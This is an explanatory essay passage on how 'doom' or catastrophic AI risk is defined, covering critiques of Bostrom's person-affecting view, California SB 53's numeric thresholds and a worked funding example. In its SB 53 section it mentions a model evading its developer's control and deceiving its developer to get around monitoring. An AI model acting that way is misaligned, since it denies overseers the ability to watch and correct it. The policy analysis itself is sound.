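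In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the choice of moral framework settles the answer in advance. Another pointed out that people alive today also care about things that life expectancy leaves out, such as whether the world continues after them. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be part of a better view.

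A third critic raised outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people made AI obey only them, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude. Adding this outcome to Bostrom's model could make a low risk of extinction intolerable. But pausing AI development would not necessarily make such a future less likely. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. A person who counts only extinction as doom might leave out that risk when deciding whether to support a pause.

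### A catastrophe defined by law

Legislators can set a threshold without waiting for philosophers to agree. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to one of two results in a single incident:

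- The death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people.
- More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

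The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Legislators chose the number 50, and no discovery about AI required it. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version of the bill that set the number at 100. An accident that killed 75 people would count under the final law but would not have met that version's death threshold.

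This definition is much broader than any in the p(doom) debate because 51 serious injuries are enough to meet it, but it is also narrower in the kinds of outcome it covers. People could gradually and peacefully hand control of the economy to AI, and there might be no deaths, property damage or single incident. Nobody would have to report a government locking in mediocre values by lawful means either, and the law explicitly excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer could therefore truthfully report a very low catastrophic risk while expecting humans to lose control of their future.

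Under the law, one warning sign can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, namely a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But it counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which again means a risk of deaths, injuries or damage.

The omission was not for lack of awareness, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) discusses loss of control and the concentration of power at some length. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action might prove unnecessary but waiting for proof might leave society unprepared. Legislators had narrowed several definitions to meet objections to the bill.

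A legislator who worries about peaceful loss of control might still prefer this threshold. A company facing a fine of up to $1 million needs to know what the law requires, and a court can count injuries more easily than it can measure humanity's lost potential. People with very different ideals can also agree that an attack that kills 51 people is bad. Under the law, officials reviewing which companies and models it covers should aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can check. Those are also good reasons to define catastrophic risk with numbers.

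Even with these numbers, a court may have to judge what was "foreseeable" or whether human oversight was "meaningful". Disasters below the threshold, or of another kind, may still be important, but preventing them would take other laws.

### Recomputing the decision

A decision-maker can check whether the definition matters by working out the best choice under each plausible rule for which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe. If the best choice is the same under every rule, the ambiguity doesn't affect that decision.

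Suppose Ana gives extinction a 5% chance and comfortable disempowerment a 20% chance, and she has money for one project. Vaccine research would cut the chance of extinction to 3%. A campaign to keep people in charge of major institutions would cut the chance of disempowerment to 15%. Inspecting AI laboratories would cut extinction to 2% and disempowerment to 14%. In each case, the probability removed goes to futures in which humans keep control.

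| What counts as doom | p(doom) now | With vaccines | With the campaign | With inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Extinction or loss of control | 25% | 23% | 20% | 16% |

Inspections are best under both rules, so if they are available, Ana can pay for them without deciding what doom means. If they are not, vaccines are best under the first rule and the campaign is best under the second, so she has to decide how bad comfortable disempowerment would be. The campaign lowers the probability of disempowerment by 5 percentage points, while vaccines lower the probability of extinction by 2, so she should choose the campaign if she thinks disempowerment is more than 40% as bad as extinction.
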